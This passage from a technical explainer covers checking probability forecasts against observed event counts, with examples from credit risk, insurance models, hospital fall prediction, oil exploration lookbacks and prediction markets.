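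Blochwitz, Hohl and colleagues (2004), in *Validating Default Probabilities on Short Time Series*, describe a test that doesn't require anyone to assume a correlation within the year. The tester calculates the gap between the observed default rate and the forecast for each year, then uses the variation between those gaps as the measure of chance:

z = (sum of the gaps) / (√T × τ),

where T is the number of years and τ is the standard deviation of the gaps. A common shock makes the gaps vary more, which automatically widens the margin of error.

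Suppose the lender forecasts a 5% default rate every year for five years and sees rates of 7.0%, 4.1%, 8.2%, 5.9% and 6.8%. The gaps add up to 7.0 percentage points and their standard deviation is 1.52, so z is 2.05. This is above the normal distribution's one-sided limit of 1.645, which would mean the forecasts are too low. But it is below the limit of 2.13 from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from five numbers, so the result is best treated as borderline.

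Blochwitz and colleagues used the normal limit in their simulations of five years with 1,000 borrowers. At the 5% level, the test rejected between 4% and 8% of correct forecasts, even when defaults were correlated. A traffic-light test, which gives each year one of four colours and judges the combination using limits that assume independence, rejected up to 11% of them.

Both tests often missed real errors when defaults were correlated. When the true default rates were half a percentage point above forecasts of 1% to 6%, the first test missed the error 37% of the time with independent defaults and 86% with correlated ones. The traffic-light test missed it 37% and 76% of the time, respectively. A lender who passes a five-year test has therefore learned little about errors of that size.

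The EBA staff paper's multi-year test uses the second-highest default rate in the period, so that a single exceptional year cannot cause a rejection. For a PD of 1%, eight years of data and an asset correlation of 5%, the limit for that rate is 2.27%. This test flagged 16.1% of exposures, while the corrected single-year test, with correlations of 5% and 80%, flagged none in 2024. Part of the difference may be due to false alarms, because the multi-year test ignores serial correlation. In simulations with a serial correlation of 40%, it rejected about 11% of correct forecasts.

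Overlapping periods should not be treated as extra years of data, because they can include the same defaults. If a bank calculates a one-year default rate every quarter, a company that defaults in November can appear in four of those rates. In *A Hypothesis Test for the Long-Term Calibration in Rating Systems*, Kurth, Nendel and Streicher (2023) calculate the correlation this overlap creates and adjust the test's limits to account for it. Their test still assumes that different borrowers default independently, so it does not allow for a recession causing many of them to default together.

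### Widening the limits

A tester with only one or two periods of data has to assume a correlation or estimate one from older data, and the estimate will be rough. Even with ten independent years of default rates, the 95% interval for their variance runs from about half the estimated value to more than three times it, and the estimate of r is about as uncertain.

It is often easier to calculate how much correlation would explain the gap. For the lender with 140 defaults, the z-score drops below 1.96 once r exceeds 0.0017, which corresponds to an asset correlation of about 0.75%. Most estimates for company loans are several times higher, so the lender can't rule out a common shock. If the gap had remained significant at an asset correlation of 10%, the exact correlation would hardly have mattered. A tester who must use an assumed value should choose it before seeing the count and show the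 result for lower and higher values too.

Wider limits reduce false alarms but make real errors harder to detect. The lender still had 40% more defaults than expected, and may want to raise the PDs or set aside more capital while waiting for another year of data.

### Forecasting the whole distribution of the count

The forecaster can also supply the margin of error by giving a probability for every possible count, as Duffie and colleagues did. The tester then doesn't need to make an assumption about correlation, because the forecast already contains one.

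To check such forecasts, the tester finds the position of each observed count in its forecast distribution. This position is called the probability integral transform, and *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) defines it for several kinds of outcome. Because counts are whole numbers, the cumulative probability jumps at each possible count, and the tester has to draw a random value within the jump at the observed count. If the forecast gave a 60% chance of fewer than seven defaults and a 15% chance of exactly seven, and seven occurred, the position is a random number between 0.60 and 0.75.

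Over many periods, correct forecasts produce positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the positions bunch at both ends, the distributions were too narrow, as happens when a forecaster ignores common shocks. If they bunch in the middle, the distributions were too wide. If most are near 1, the expected counts were too low. For forecasts of successive, non-overlapping periods, the positions should also show no pattern over time. In the corporate default data, a run of high or low positions was evidence against the model without a hidden factor (p = 0.004), but not against the model with one (p = 0.62).

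As with totals, errors can cancel out. Distributions that are too high in some years and too low in others push the positions towards the ends, while distributions that are too wide pull them towards the middle. A forecaster who makes both mistakes may therefore still produce an even spread. Resin and colleagues describe a stricter standard, which requires the outcomes that follow each particular forecast distribution to have that same distribution. This is ordinary calibration for yes-or-no events, but it is hard to check for counts because a lender with 20 annual forecasts has probably never issued the same distribution twice.

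## When the check is informative and when it misleads

A count check is informative if correct forecasts would probably pass it and seriously wrong ones would probably fail. That depends on eight conditions.

| Condition | Sign that it is broken |
|---|---|
| The cases played no part in building or adjusting the forecasts | The expected and observed counts agree exactly |
| Every case on the original list has an outcome | There are fewer outcomes than forecasts, or the cases settled so far are mostly events |
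| Nobody changed the outcomes by acting on the forecasts | The event rate drops suddenly at the forecast level where people start to act |
| The forecaster could not steer the result | All the forecasts are close to the overall rate, or the errors change direction before an assessment |
| The portfolio has enough expected events | An error large enough to matter would usually go undetected |
| The tester chose the groups before seeing outcomes | The results cover one unusual group, with no record of how many others the tester tried |
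| The margin of error allows for common shocks | Most groups miss in the same direction in the same period |
| The tester checked low and high forecasts separately | Only the total is available |

Even a check that meets all eight conditions cannot show that each probability was right, because cases with the same forecast can have different risks.

### Why a match on the training data means nothing

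Logistic regression gives each case a score s, which is an intercept plus a weighted sum of the inputs, and converts it into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The software picks the intercept and weights that maximise the log-likelihood of the outcomes y:

Σ[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] = Σ[ys − ln(1 + e^s)].

Raising the intercept raises every score s by the same amount. The derivative of ys is y and the derivative of ln(1 + e^s) is p, so the log-likelihood changes at the rate Σ(y − p). At the maximum this rate is zero, so the observed count Σy exactly equals the expected count Σp.

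The proof holds even if the model predicts poorly. Suppose a lender fits a logistic regression to 2,000 past borrowers using only their shoe sizes. If 140 of them defaulted, the forecasts will add up to 140. For the same reason, the counts also match in each region that has its own term in the model.

Actuaries call this the balance property. In *The balance property in neural network modelling*, Wüthrich (2021) notes that it holds even for a completely wrong model. It can fail if the modeller penalises large weights to prevent overfitting and includes the intercept in the penalty.

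### Neural networks and boosted trees that miss the total

The last layer of a neural network that forecasts a yes-or-no event is a logistic regression on features computed by the earlier layers. If training continued until the loss reached its minimum, the predicted and observed totals would match on the training data, by the same proof. But modellers usually stop earlier to prevent overfitting, when Σ(y − p) is generally not zero, so the predicted total can be wrong even on the training data.

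Wüthrich measured the error in forecasts of whether a French car insurance policy would have at least one claim. Wüthrich trained the networks on 610,212 policies, of which 30,555 had a claim, and tested them on another 67,801. The three networks in the table differ only in their random starting weights.

| Model | Loss on test policies | Expected count on training policies |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every policy | 0.4070 | 30,555 |
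| Logistic regression | 0.3901 | 30,555 |
| Network, start 1 | 0.3813 | 31,392 |
| Network, start 2 | 0.3810 | 29,309 |
| Network, start 3 | 0.3824 | 29,998 |

(The loss is twice the log loss.)

All three networks beat logistic regression on individual policies. The network with the lowest loss had the worst total, predicting 1,246 too few claims. Over 50 random starts, the average forecast ranged from about 4.5% to 5.6%, while the true figure was 5.0%. An insurer could therefore have set its overall prices 10% too low or 12% too high, depending on the random start.

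Wüthrich's correction freezes the earlier layers and refits the last one as a logistic regression, which makes the predicted and observed totals match exactly on the training data. It also reduced the test loss slightly for all three networks, to 0.3810, 0.3806 and 0.3815. A simpler correction shifts only the intercept. Wüthrich also tried adding a penalty during training for the difference between the two totals, but this worked badly. The strongest penalty brought the predicted total close to the right value but raised the test loss to 0.3911, worse than that of logistic regression.

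A forecast corrected to match the total on old policies can still give the wrong total on new ones. The constant forecast of 5.007% matches the training data exactly, and on the test policies it gives an expected count of 3,395. Its loss there implies that about 5.17% of the policies, or roughly 3,505, had a claim. The z-score is 1.9, so the difference could be chance.

Charpentier, Denuit and Trufin (2021), in *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning*, report a larger miss for boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. They used the same French data to predict the number of claims per policy per year. The overall rate was 0.101, but the boosted trees' predictions for new policies averaged 0.082. A standard regression averaged 0.109. (These averages ignore how long each policy lasted, so even a model with the right total need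 not average exactly 0.101.)

They attribute the poor total to the Poisson loss, which is π − y ln π for a prediction π and an observed number of claims y, apart from terms that don't depend on π. Lower predictions reduce the first term, so a flexible model that follows the claims closely can have a good loss and a poor total. However, the loss does penalize a wrong total slightly. For any set of predictions, the loss on those cases is lowest when the predictions are all multiplied by the factor that makes the totals match. If every prediction is 19% too low, the loss rises by only about 0.002 per full-year policy, while the loss of a constant forecast is about 0.33.

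A software setting may also explain much of the gap. Charpentier and colleagues report giving the boosting program each policy's duration as an offset (an amount added to the score), but a Poisson model of this kind needs the logarithm of the duration. If they used the raw duration, that alone would lower the average to about 0.08. Wüthrich's networks are therefore stronger evidence that a model with a good loss can still predict the total badly.

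Charpentier and colleagues propose autocalibration, which extends calibration to counts and amounts. It requires the average observed claims among policies with the same prediction to equal that prediction. To achieve this, they replace each prediction with the average claim rate of the 5% of policies whose predictions are closest to it. This raised the boosted trees' average prediction from 0.082 to 0.104. Multiplying every prediction by one number would also correct the total, but it could not correct both low predictions that were too low and high predictions that were too high.

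Later papers routinely make such corrections. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) finds that the original premiums for 677,991 French motor policies were much too low for the highest-risk customers, and corrects them by premium level and customer group. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026), which predicts what insurers will eventually pay on open claims, calls the bias from early stopping well known. It rescales each network's predictions to match the total and averages the predictions of ten networks. *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) uses the same rescaling.

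Some simpler models also need a correction. Probit regression, which replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution, generally produces probabilities that do not sum to the number of events in the training data. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, proves that for models of this type, requiring the totals to match during fitting is at least as accurate in large samples as shifting the intercept afterwards.

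### Missing and late outcomes

Leaving out cases with missing outcomes biases the count if outcomes are more likely to be missing when the event happened, or when it did not. This has the same effect as choosing groups by their outcomes.

Questions with a deadline are a common example. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 1,000 events a 20% chance of happening by the end of December. If the 200 events that happen are spread evenly over the year, 100 have happened by the end of June. The other 900 questions are still open, because nobody can settle a "no" before the deadline.

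| What the tester does | Expected | Observed | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In June, counts only the settled questions | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| In June, treats open questions as non-events | 200 | 100 | −7.9 |
| Waits until the end of December | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The same correct forecasts look far too low by the first method and far too high by the second. A tester should select questions by their deadline, not by the date they were settled. To get a result in June, the tester needs forecasts for June, which here would be 10% each.

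Missing outcomes can also hide an error. The lender who forecast 5% for 2,000 borrowers when the true rate was 7% saw 140 defaults. Suppose the lender had sold 200 of the loans during the year, mostly to get rid of borrowers in trouble, and 50 of those borrowers defaulted. The lender's own records would then show 90 defaults among 1,800 borrowers, exactly the count expected from a 5% forecast.

If the forecasts had been right, there would have been 100 defaults, 40 of them among the sold loans. The lender would have expected 90 defaults in the remaining portfolio and seen 60, for a z-score of −3.2, so the check would have rejected correct forecasts even though it passed the wrong ones.

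The tester can see how much the missing outcomes could matter by counting them all as non-events and then all as events. With ten missing among the 2,000 borrowers, the observed count can change by at most ten, or about one standard deviation. With 200 missing, it could change by about 20 standard deviations, so the check would be useless unless the lender could trace the sold loans.

If a case leaves for reasons unrelated to its risk, such as a patient moving to another city, the tester can adjust the expected count to include only the time the case was observed. If the risk is constant through the year, a patient with a 5% annual risk who leaves after six months adds 1 − √0.95, or about 0.025, to the expected count. This adjustment doesn't work for the sold loans, because the lender chose them for their risk.

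### Forecasts that change the outcome

People often forecast bad events in order to prevent them. Suppose a hospital model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of a serious fall, and these forecasts would be accurate if nobody acted on them. Nurses see the forecasts and watch these patients closely, which halves the risk. About 20 patients fall instead of the expected 40. The model fails the check, with a z-score of −4.1, because the nurses used its forecasts to prevent falls.

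The check can also make a forecast that is too low look accurate, which can be more dangerous. If the model had forecast 20% and the nurses had watched the same patients anyway, the 20 falls would have matched the expected count exactly. A manager might then decide that patients with a 20% risk don't need extra attention, and without it the number of falls would double.

A forecast can also cause the event it predicts. A bank that forecasts a high risk that a firm will default may cut the firm's credit, leaving it unable to pay its suppliers. If this raises the firm's risk from 10% to the 20% the bank forecast, the forecast will pass a count check, even though the firm would have been safer without the forecast.

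A tester can detect such effects by looking for a sudden change in the observed event rate at the forecast level where people start to act. Suppose nurses watch every patient whose forecast chance of falling is at least 30%. If patients forecast at 29% fall about 29% of the time but those at 31% fall only about 15% of the time, the nurses' monitoring is the most likely explanation, because a faulty model would rarely produce such a sharp drop at exactly that point. The effect is harder to spot when staff watch patients gradually more closely as forecasts rise, because the results look like those of forecasts that are too extreme.

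The cleanest remedy is to run the model silently first, recording its forecasts without showing them to anyone who could act on them. If that would be unethical, the tester can limit the check to forecasts too low to prompt action. That check is still fair, but it provides no information about the patients with the highest forecasts. Lenders face a similar limit when they refuse loans to the riskiest applicants, because they can't observe whether those applicants would have defaulted.

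### Gaming the check

The easiest way to pass the check is to give every case the overall event rate, as Anna did when she forecast a 30% chance of rain every day. The tester can catch this by measuring discrimination, or by grouping the cases by an input that affects the outcome, such as a borrower's missed payments.

A forecaster can also use later forecasts to offset earlier misses. Suppose Anna forecasts a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, but it rains on only 50. She is then certain of rain on 67 more days, and it rains on all of them. If she forecasts 100% on those days, her record at 70% stays bad, but if she forecasts 70%, it will have rained on 117 of the 167 days with that forecast, or 70.1%.

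| Forecast on the last 67 days | Expected wet days | Observed wet days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, her real belief | 137 | 117 | 0.174 |
| 70%, to repair her record | 116.9 | 117 | 0.210 |

The dishonest forecasts pass the count check almost perfectly but get a worse Brier score. Splitting the record by date would also expose them, because the z-score is −4.4 for the first 100 days and 5.4 for the last 67.

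#### Calibration without knowledge of the weather

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee long-run calibration for any sequence of weather. Oakes showed that every fixed forecasting rule fails to be calibrated on some sequence, so the forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random.

One simple procedure allows only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100%. For each forecast, it keeps a running gap, which is the observed number of wet days minus the expected number. The gap can never be negative at 0% or positive at 100%. If some gap is exactly zero, the procedure uses that forecast. Otherwise, the gap must change from positive to negative between two neighbouring forecasts.

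Suppose it has rained on 4 more days than expected after forecasts of 30%, and on 2 fewer than expected after forecasts of 40%. The procedure chooses its next forecast at random, picking 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. Rain would widen the gap at 30% if that forecast was picked, or narrow the gap at 40% if that one was, and a dry day would do the reverse. When each effect is weighted by the size of the existing gap, the two nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains. The gaps therefore grow too slowly to matter in the long run, and the forecasts end up calibrated to within roughly 10 percentage points, the spacing between them. A finer set of forecasts gives closer calibration but takes longer.

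The procedure needs regular feedback, so a bank that rates all its borrowers in January can't use it to adjust that year's predicted count. The procedure is a bigger concern when a forecaster issues hundreds of forecasts and learns each result before making the next.

#### The calibeating reply

Foster and Sergiu Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that testers should judge expertise by the Brier score, not by calibration alone. The score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, which measures how much outcomes vary among cases with the same forecast. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can make the calibration part small, but reducing the refinement part requires separating wet days from dry ones.

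They then ask whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing that information. Their method replaces each forecast with how often the event followed that forecast in the past. If it has rained on 40% of the days when the forecaster said 70%, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. They prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration part, whatever the weather, as long as the original forecasts come from a fixed, finite list. They call this "calibeating".

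Anna's records show why honesty is better. If she tells the truth about the last 67 days, someone can later replace her 70% forecasts with 50% and reduce her Brier score from 0.174 to 0.150. If she says 70% throughout, her forecasts are already calibrated, but her score stays at 0.210 because relabelling them cannot separate the certain days from the uncertain ones.

The simple method may itself be slightly miscalibrated, so Foster and Hart also give a randomised version that guarantees calibration.

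### Different risks behind the same forecast

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that assigns some patients a 60% risk of cancer. Half of them might be certain to have it while the other half have a 20% risk. The average risk is 60%, so the predicted and observed counts will match, but the forecast is wrong for every patient.

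They measure such differences with the grouping loss. For the Brier score, this is the average squared difference between each case's true probability and the average true probability among cases with the same forecast. The expected score then has three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

For the cancer patients, the score of 0.24 is the sum of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.16 and an irreducible loss of 0.08, which would remain even if each patient's risk were known perfectly. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) explains that recalibration cannot directly reduce the grouping loss, because it gives all patients with the same forecast the same new forecast.

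Nobody can observe the true probabilities, but a tester can find a lower limit for the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues took cases with similar forecasts and used half of them to find a split that separated events from non-events. They then compared the two groups' event rates in the other half and subtracted the difference expected from chance. The method needs each case's inputs as well as its forecast, and Lane notes that some models don't provide the inputs.

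In a test of 15 image-recognition networks on 30,000 unusual pictures, such as paintings, tattoos and origami, most networks had a substantial grouping loss. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was calibrated after a correction, yet it was strongly overconfident about one group of pictures and underconfident about the other. The networks showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those used for training. Trusting a calibrated model is therefore riskiest on cases unlike those it was trained on.

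In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small language model, for people's birth dates and estimated its confidence from how consistently it repeated each answer. Overall, its confidence was close to the share of correct answers, but this hid differences by nationality. The match was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

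Yet the measured grouping loss was only about 0.001, compared with a Brier score of 0.057. If the differences were spread evenly over all the questions, each would be about 3 percentage points. The measured loss is a lower limit, and it averages over everyone, so large errors for a small group barely affect it. For questions about who composed a piece of music, the loss was about 0.005, or 7 percentage points by the same conversion.

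Two good models can disagree about the same patient's risk. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* cites a comparison of Framingham and QRISK2, two widely used models of heart disease risk. They had similar calibration and discrimination, but differed considerably in which patients they rated as high risk. Both can be calibrated because each prediction is an average over patients the model treats as similar, and the two models group patients differently.

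*The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimates that 3.8 million patients in England could be misclassified as needing cholesterol-lowering statins, depending on the model used. Most of this misclassification comes from whether the model accounts for changes in the rate of heart disease. A count check on recent patients should detect part of that error, since it shifts many forecasts in the same direction. Other modeling choices, such as which inputs to include, can change individual forecasts while leaving the predicted total almost the same.

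*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that differences in risk among cases with the same forecast are most likely to cause mistakes when the calibrated probability is near the level at which the decision changes. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 10%. If borrowers forecast at 9% are an even mix of 4% and 14% risks, the lender accepts them all, including the half it should refuse. If borrowers forecast at 2% are a mix of 1% and 3% risks, the lender is right to accept them all.

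## What count checks have found in oil exploration, markets and AI forecasts

Before drilling every exploration well, a company writes down the probability that it will find oil or gas, and the well turns out to be either a discovery or a dry hole. A prospect's first well is a one-off event, but a company that drills fifty prospects can compare its number of discoveries with the sum of its forecast probabilities. Prediction markets, replications of scientific experiments and forecasting tournaments allow the same comparison for other one-off events.

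### ExxonMobil's 553 prospects

Rudolph and Goulding judged ExxonMobil's forecasts to be objective for all the wells taken together and found that they separated risky prospects from safer ones. Bond, Citron and Weaver (2022), in *Recommended practices in exploration assurance*, count 553 prospects in that record.

Later summaries of the study give different success rates. *Managing Uncertainties for Exploration Success*, a 2019 conference abstract, gives an economic success rate of 35% for about 550 wells, slightly above the forecasts. A well is an economic success if it finds enough oil or gas to be worth producing, and a geological success if it finds some. A lecture summary from the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG) gives about 30%. These rates imply roughly 190 and 165 successes. If the forecasts were right, the count would have a standard deviation of at most 11, so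 the summaries differ by more than two standard deviations. Neither summary gives the expected count, which is needed to calculate a z-score.

A check of 553 wells has about an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 6 percentage points. ExxonMobil's geologists were therefore probably not far off overall, but the check could easily have missed an average error of 2 or 3 points.

The geologists' forecasts were too low for prospects with direct hydrocarbon indicators, which are seismic signals that may come from the oil or gas itself. These prospects succeeded about twice as often as the others. Since the overall forecasts were only slightly too low, those for the remaining prospects must have been about right or a little too high.

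### Eighty wells in Mexico

Milkov (2022), a geologist at the Colorado School of Mines, found a much larger error in forecasts that Mexico's oil regulator had presented in public meetings. Geological results were known for 80 of the prospects, which had been drilled by state-owned Pemex and 20 other companies. The forecast chance of a discovery averaged 35%, so 28 discoveries were expected, but the companies made 46.

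| Forecast | Wells | Expected discoveries | Observed discoveries | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 8 | 1.4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 21–40% | 52 | 15.6 | 27 | 3.4 |
| 41–60% | 18 | 9.6 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 61–80% | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Total | 80 | 28 | 46 | 4.4 |

(The counts in each band follow from the percentages that Milkov reports.)

The geologists' forecasts were too low in every band, so their main error was underestimating the overall success rate. They could still tell better prospects from worse ones. Prospects with a forecast above 35% succeeded 74% of the time, and the rest succeeded 46% of the time. The success rates of the two groups differed by 28 percentage points, compared with a difference of 23 points between their forecasts.

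All three types of company made the same error. Pemex expected 16.6 discoveries from 46 wells and made 28, for a z-score of 3.5. Local companies expected 4 from 12 wells and made 8 (z = 2.5), while international companies expected 7.3 from 22 and made 10 (z = 1.2). An earlier version of the study, *Critical Comparison of Pre-drill Assessments and Drilling Outcomes* (Milkov, 2021), covered 61 wells and found nearly the same gap, with a success rate of 59% against an average forecast of 37%.

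If the wells were independent, chance is not a plausible explanation, because Milkov calculated that correct forecasts would then lead to 46 or more discoveries only about 0.0015% of the time. But wells that depend on the same source rock can succeed or fail together. An average correlation of 0.05 between pairs of wells would bring the z-score below 2. An average that high seems unlikely, since the wells lay in several basins, both onshore and offshore.

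The forecasts and the count may have defined success differently, which could explain part of the gap. Milkov counted any discovery of oil or gas that would flow, because the forecasts appeared to use that definition, but the regulator did not state which definition applied. Another definition, developed at Exxon, requires a minimum volume, usually between 1 and 10 million barrels. The smallest Mexican discovery held about 90,000 barrels. If the companies had forecast the chance of reaching a minimum volume, around ten of the 46 discoveries would have to fall below it to bring the gap within two standard deviations.

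#### The volumes matched by luck

Companies also forecast how much oil they will find if a well succeeds. Multiplying each forecast volume by the well's chance of success and adding the results gives an expected total. For the 71 Mexican wells with known volumes, the companies expected 3,325 million barrels and found 2,966 million, only 11% less.

This close match hid large errors in both directions. Pemex found 2.4 times as much as expected, and the international companies found a third of what they expected. After the first 53 wells, the total was half the expected volume. Four unexpectedly large Pemex discoveries then made up most of the difference. A few large wells can dominate a volume total, so the total is much weaker evidence about the forecasts than a count of the same wells.

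### The same error in other countries

Milkov compares the Mexican wells with earlier studies, which allow rough z-scores.

| Wells | Number | Expected discoveries | Observed discoveries | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1990–2002 | 300 | 87 | 134 | 6.0 |
| Netherlands, 2005–2018 | 126 | 67 | about 81 | 2.5 |
| One company in Norway, 2011–2015 | 25 | 6.5 | 13 | 3.0 |

All three sets of forecasts were too low. The single company also failed to distinguish good prospects from bad ones, as its forecasts averaged 25% for the wells that found oil or gas and 27% for the dry ones.

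The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* (2018) confirm that companies in Norway understated the chance of success and overstated the volume. Each company gave a volume range that should contain 80% of its discoveries, with 10% above and 10% below. Of the oil discoveries between 2007 and 2016, 58% fell inside the range, 36% below it and 6% above it.

The optimizer's curse can help explain why the volume forecasts were too high, because companies prefer to drill prospects that look large, and these include many overestimates. The curse should also have made the forecast chances of success too high, but they were too low, so explorers' caution must have outweighed this effect. In any case, companies in Mexico selected prospects only weakly by their chance of success. The average forecast there was 33% for all prospects and 34% for those that companies drilled.

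Milkov blames the persistent errors partly on explorers who neglect historical success rates. He also points out that recent studies by oil companies report good forecasts, while independent studies find poor ones. Companies can choose whether to publish their records, and those with good records are more likely to do so. ExxonMobil's result therefore calls for some caution, although the company's long-standing review process may have improved its forecasts.

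#### Why the well failed

Some checks examine the parts of a forecast. A prospect needs a source of oil or gas, a porous rock to hold it and a trap to stop it escaping. Geologists estimate the chance of each and multiply the chances. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Fact box 3.4 Analysing dry exploration wells* (2020) covers more than 300 drilling targets. In the Norwegian Sea, problems with the source were the main predicted risk for 22% of targets but accounted for over 40% of the failures.

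The directorate concluded that companies underestimate the risk of a missing source. This comparison is weaker than a count check, because a prospect can fail for reasons other than the most likely one. If every prospect had a 60% chance of a working source and a 50% chance of a working trap, the trap would be the main risk for all of them, but we would still expect 40 source failures and 50 trap failures among 100 prospects. A fair test would add up the predicted failures of each kind and compare the totals with the observed counts.

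### Why a handful of wells proves nothing

Suppose a small company drills five wells and forecasts a 35% chance of success for each. If the forecasts are right, there is a 12% chance that all five will be dry and a 5.4% chance of four or more discoveries. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the company would reject the forecasts only if all five wells succeeded. If the true chance were 58%, as in Mexico, that would happen less than 7% of the time. The company would need about 34 wells for an 80% chance of detecting an error that large.

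In a 2017 article for SPE Norway, part of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the geophysicist Balakrishnan Kunjan used simulated wells with true success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% to show how small samples can mislead. The observed rates settled at those values over thousands of trials, but over the first ten they crossed one another so often that forecasts matching the true rates looked wrong.

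Kunjan advises small companies to plan for survival instead. If each well has a 25% chance of success, a company needs eight wells for a 90% chance of at least one discovery. If each has a 50% chance, three wells give nearly the same chance. These figures assume that the wells' outcomes are independent, so a company that drills all eight in one play (a group of prospects with similar geology) may face a much larger risk of finding nothing.

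A short record also gives a poor estimate of the next well's chance of success. *A practical guide to the use of success versus failure statistics* (Peel and Brooks, 2016) recommends the rule of succession, which estimates this chance as (s + 1) / (n + 2) after s successes in n wells. Three successes in three wells give 80% instead of 100%. But the formula starts from 50% before any wells are drilled, which is too high for most exploration. A company in an area where about a third of wells succeed would do better to start from that rate.

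Anadarko, a US oil company, drilled over 50 exploration wells between 2004 and 2018. Boyd (2019), in *Anadarko Petroleum Exploration Lookback 2004-18*, reports that the company's forecasts were good between 30% and 80%, too low between 20% and 29%, and too high above 80%. Results from small groups of wells are easy to overinterpret, and Boyd does not give the counts in each band. If ten wells had a forecast of 25%, even five discoveries would not be strong evidence of an error, since correct forecasts would produce at least that many 8% of the time.

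Boyd adds that the forecasts did best in years with more than ten wells and worst in years with few. Even correct forecasts would show this pattern, because success rates vary more in small samples.

### What the industry recommends

Bond and colleagues recommend that an independent team, reporting directly to the head of exploration, review every forecast before drilling. The team should put its advice in writing, because years can pass before a company drills the well. After drilling, it should compare the forecast with the result and tell managers and geologists what it learned. A company that drills few wells should combine results from several years.

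In one reported case, a company drilled at least 28 exploration wells a year. In each of the first three years, it found much less oil than forecast. It then offered staff a reward if the year's total fell between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the forecast, and results improved. However, even perfect forecasts would earn this reward in only 40% of years, and staff could raise their chances by making the forecast range too wide.

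In the seventh year, the company drilled 48 wells and found far more than it had forecast. The excess came from two wells where geologists had made the same mistake in converting seismic travel times into depths. The company was able to correct the mistake because it reviewed each well. It could not have identified the mistake from the total alone.

The evidence that such reviews improve forecasts comes mostly from companies comparing their own results before and after introducing them, without a control group. Bond and colleagues also work for a consultancy that runs workshops for these review teams. Citron (2020), in *Performance Tracking*, reports a survey in which 37 of 48 company teams said they regularly reviewed completed wells. Only 40% of those 37 shared the results with the exploration staff, who make the forecasts.

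### Prediction markets and cheap long shots

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Traders often read a price of 8 cents as an 8% chance, so a tester can group contracts by price and compare the number of events that happened in each group with the number the prices implied.

The best-known error in such markets is the favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. A small error in probability can mean a large loss. If 1,000 independent contracts that each pay $1 for a win cost 5 cents each, the prices imply 50 winners. If only 20 win, the z-score is −4.4 and buyers lose 60% of their money.

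#### Losses of 60% on Kalshi

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found that buyers on Kalshi, a US market, lost over 60% of their money on contracts priced below 10 cents and made a small profit on those above 50 cents. The study covered 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events from 2021 to April 2025, using the last price on the closing day and on up to ten earlier days.

The data include both sides of every contract, for a total of 313,972 prices. If one trader pays 8 cents for Yes, another pays 92 cents for No, and exactly one of them wins. The prices therefore implied 156,986 winners, which was exactly the number observed. These totals would have matched however bad the prices were, so only the counts within groups could reveal an error.

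With each price weighted equally, the average return was about −20%. About a third of the prices were 10 cents or less, and a 60% loss on a third of the contracts would account for nearly all of the average loss.

Fees explain only a small part of the loss. At 5 cents, a trader who accepted an offer paid a fee, before rounding, of about 7% of the price, and the trader who made the offer paid none. The minimum price of 1 cent may matter more. A buyer who pays 1 cent for an outcome with a 0.1% chance loses 90% on average.

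The number of prices greatly overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the same contract can appear on 11 days and contracts on the same event depend on each other. Bürgi and colleagues found the bias in many types of market, so a single unusual event is unlikely to explain it. They also found some evidence that the bias is shrinking.

#### Polymarket and the choice of weights

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades on Polymarket, another large market, from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated returns for about 561 million purchases with a known outcome, assuming that buyers held their contracts to the end. Polymarket groups related questions under one event, such as the separate questions for each candidate in the 2024 US presidential election.

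| What gets equal weight | Return below 10 cents | 95% interval | Observed minus implied win rate, percentage points | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each question | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 | +0.28% |
| Each dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 | +0.39% |

(For the win rates in the dollar row, each contract has equal weight.)

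In the first row, long shots won slightly more often than their prices implied but still lost money on average. A count check and an average return can point in opposite directions for the same contracts because returns are measured relative to price. For example, suppose contracts priced at 1 cent never win, and an equal number priced at 9 cents win 11% of the time. The errors in probability are −1 and +2 percentage points, which average +0.5, while the returns are −100% and +22%, which average −39%.

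The sign changes in the last row because giving each event equal weight reduces the influence of events with many questions, which tended to have worse returns on long shots. The dollar-weighted loss is larger because buyers spent the most on events where long shots did badly.

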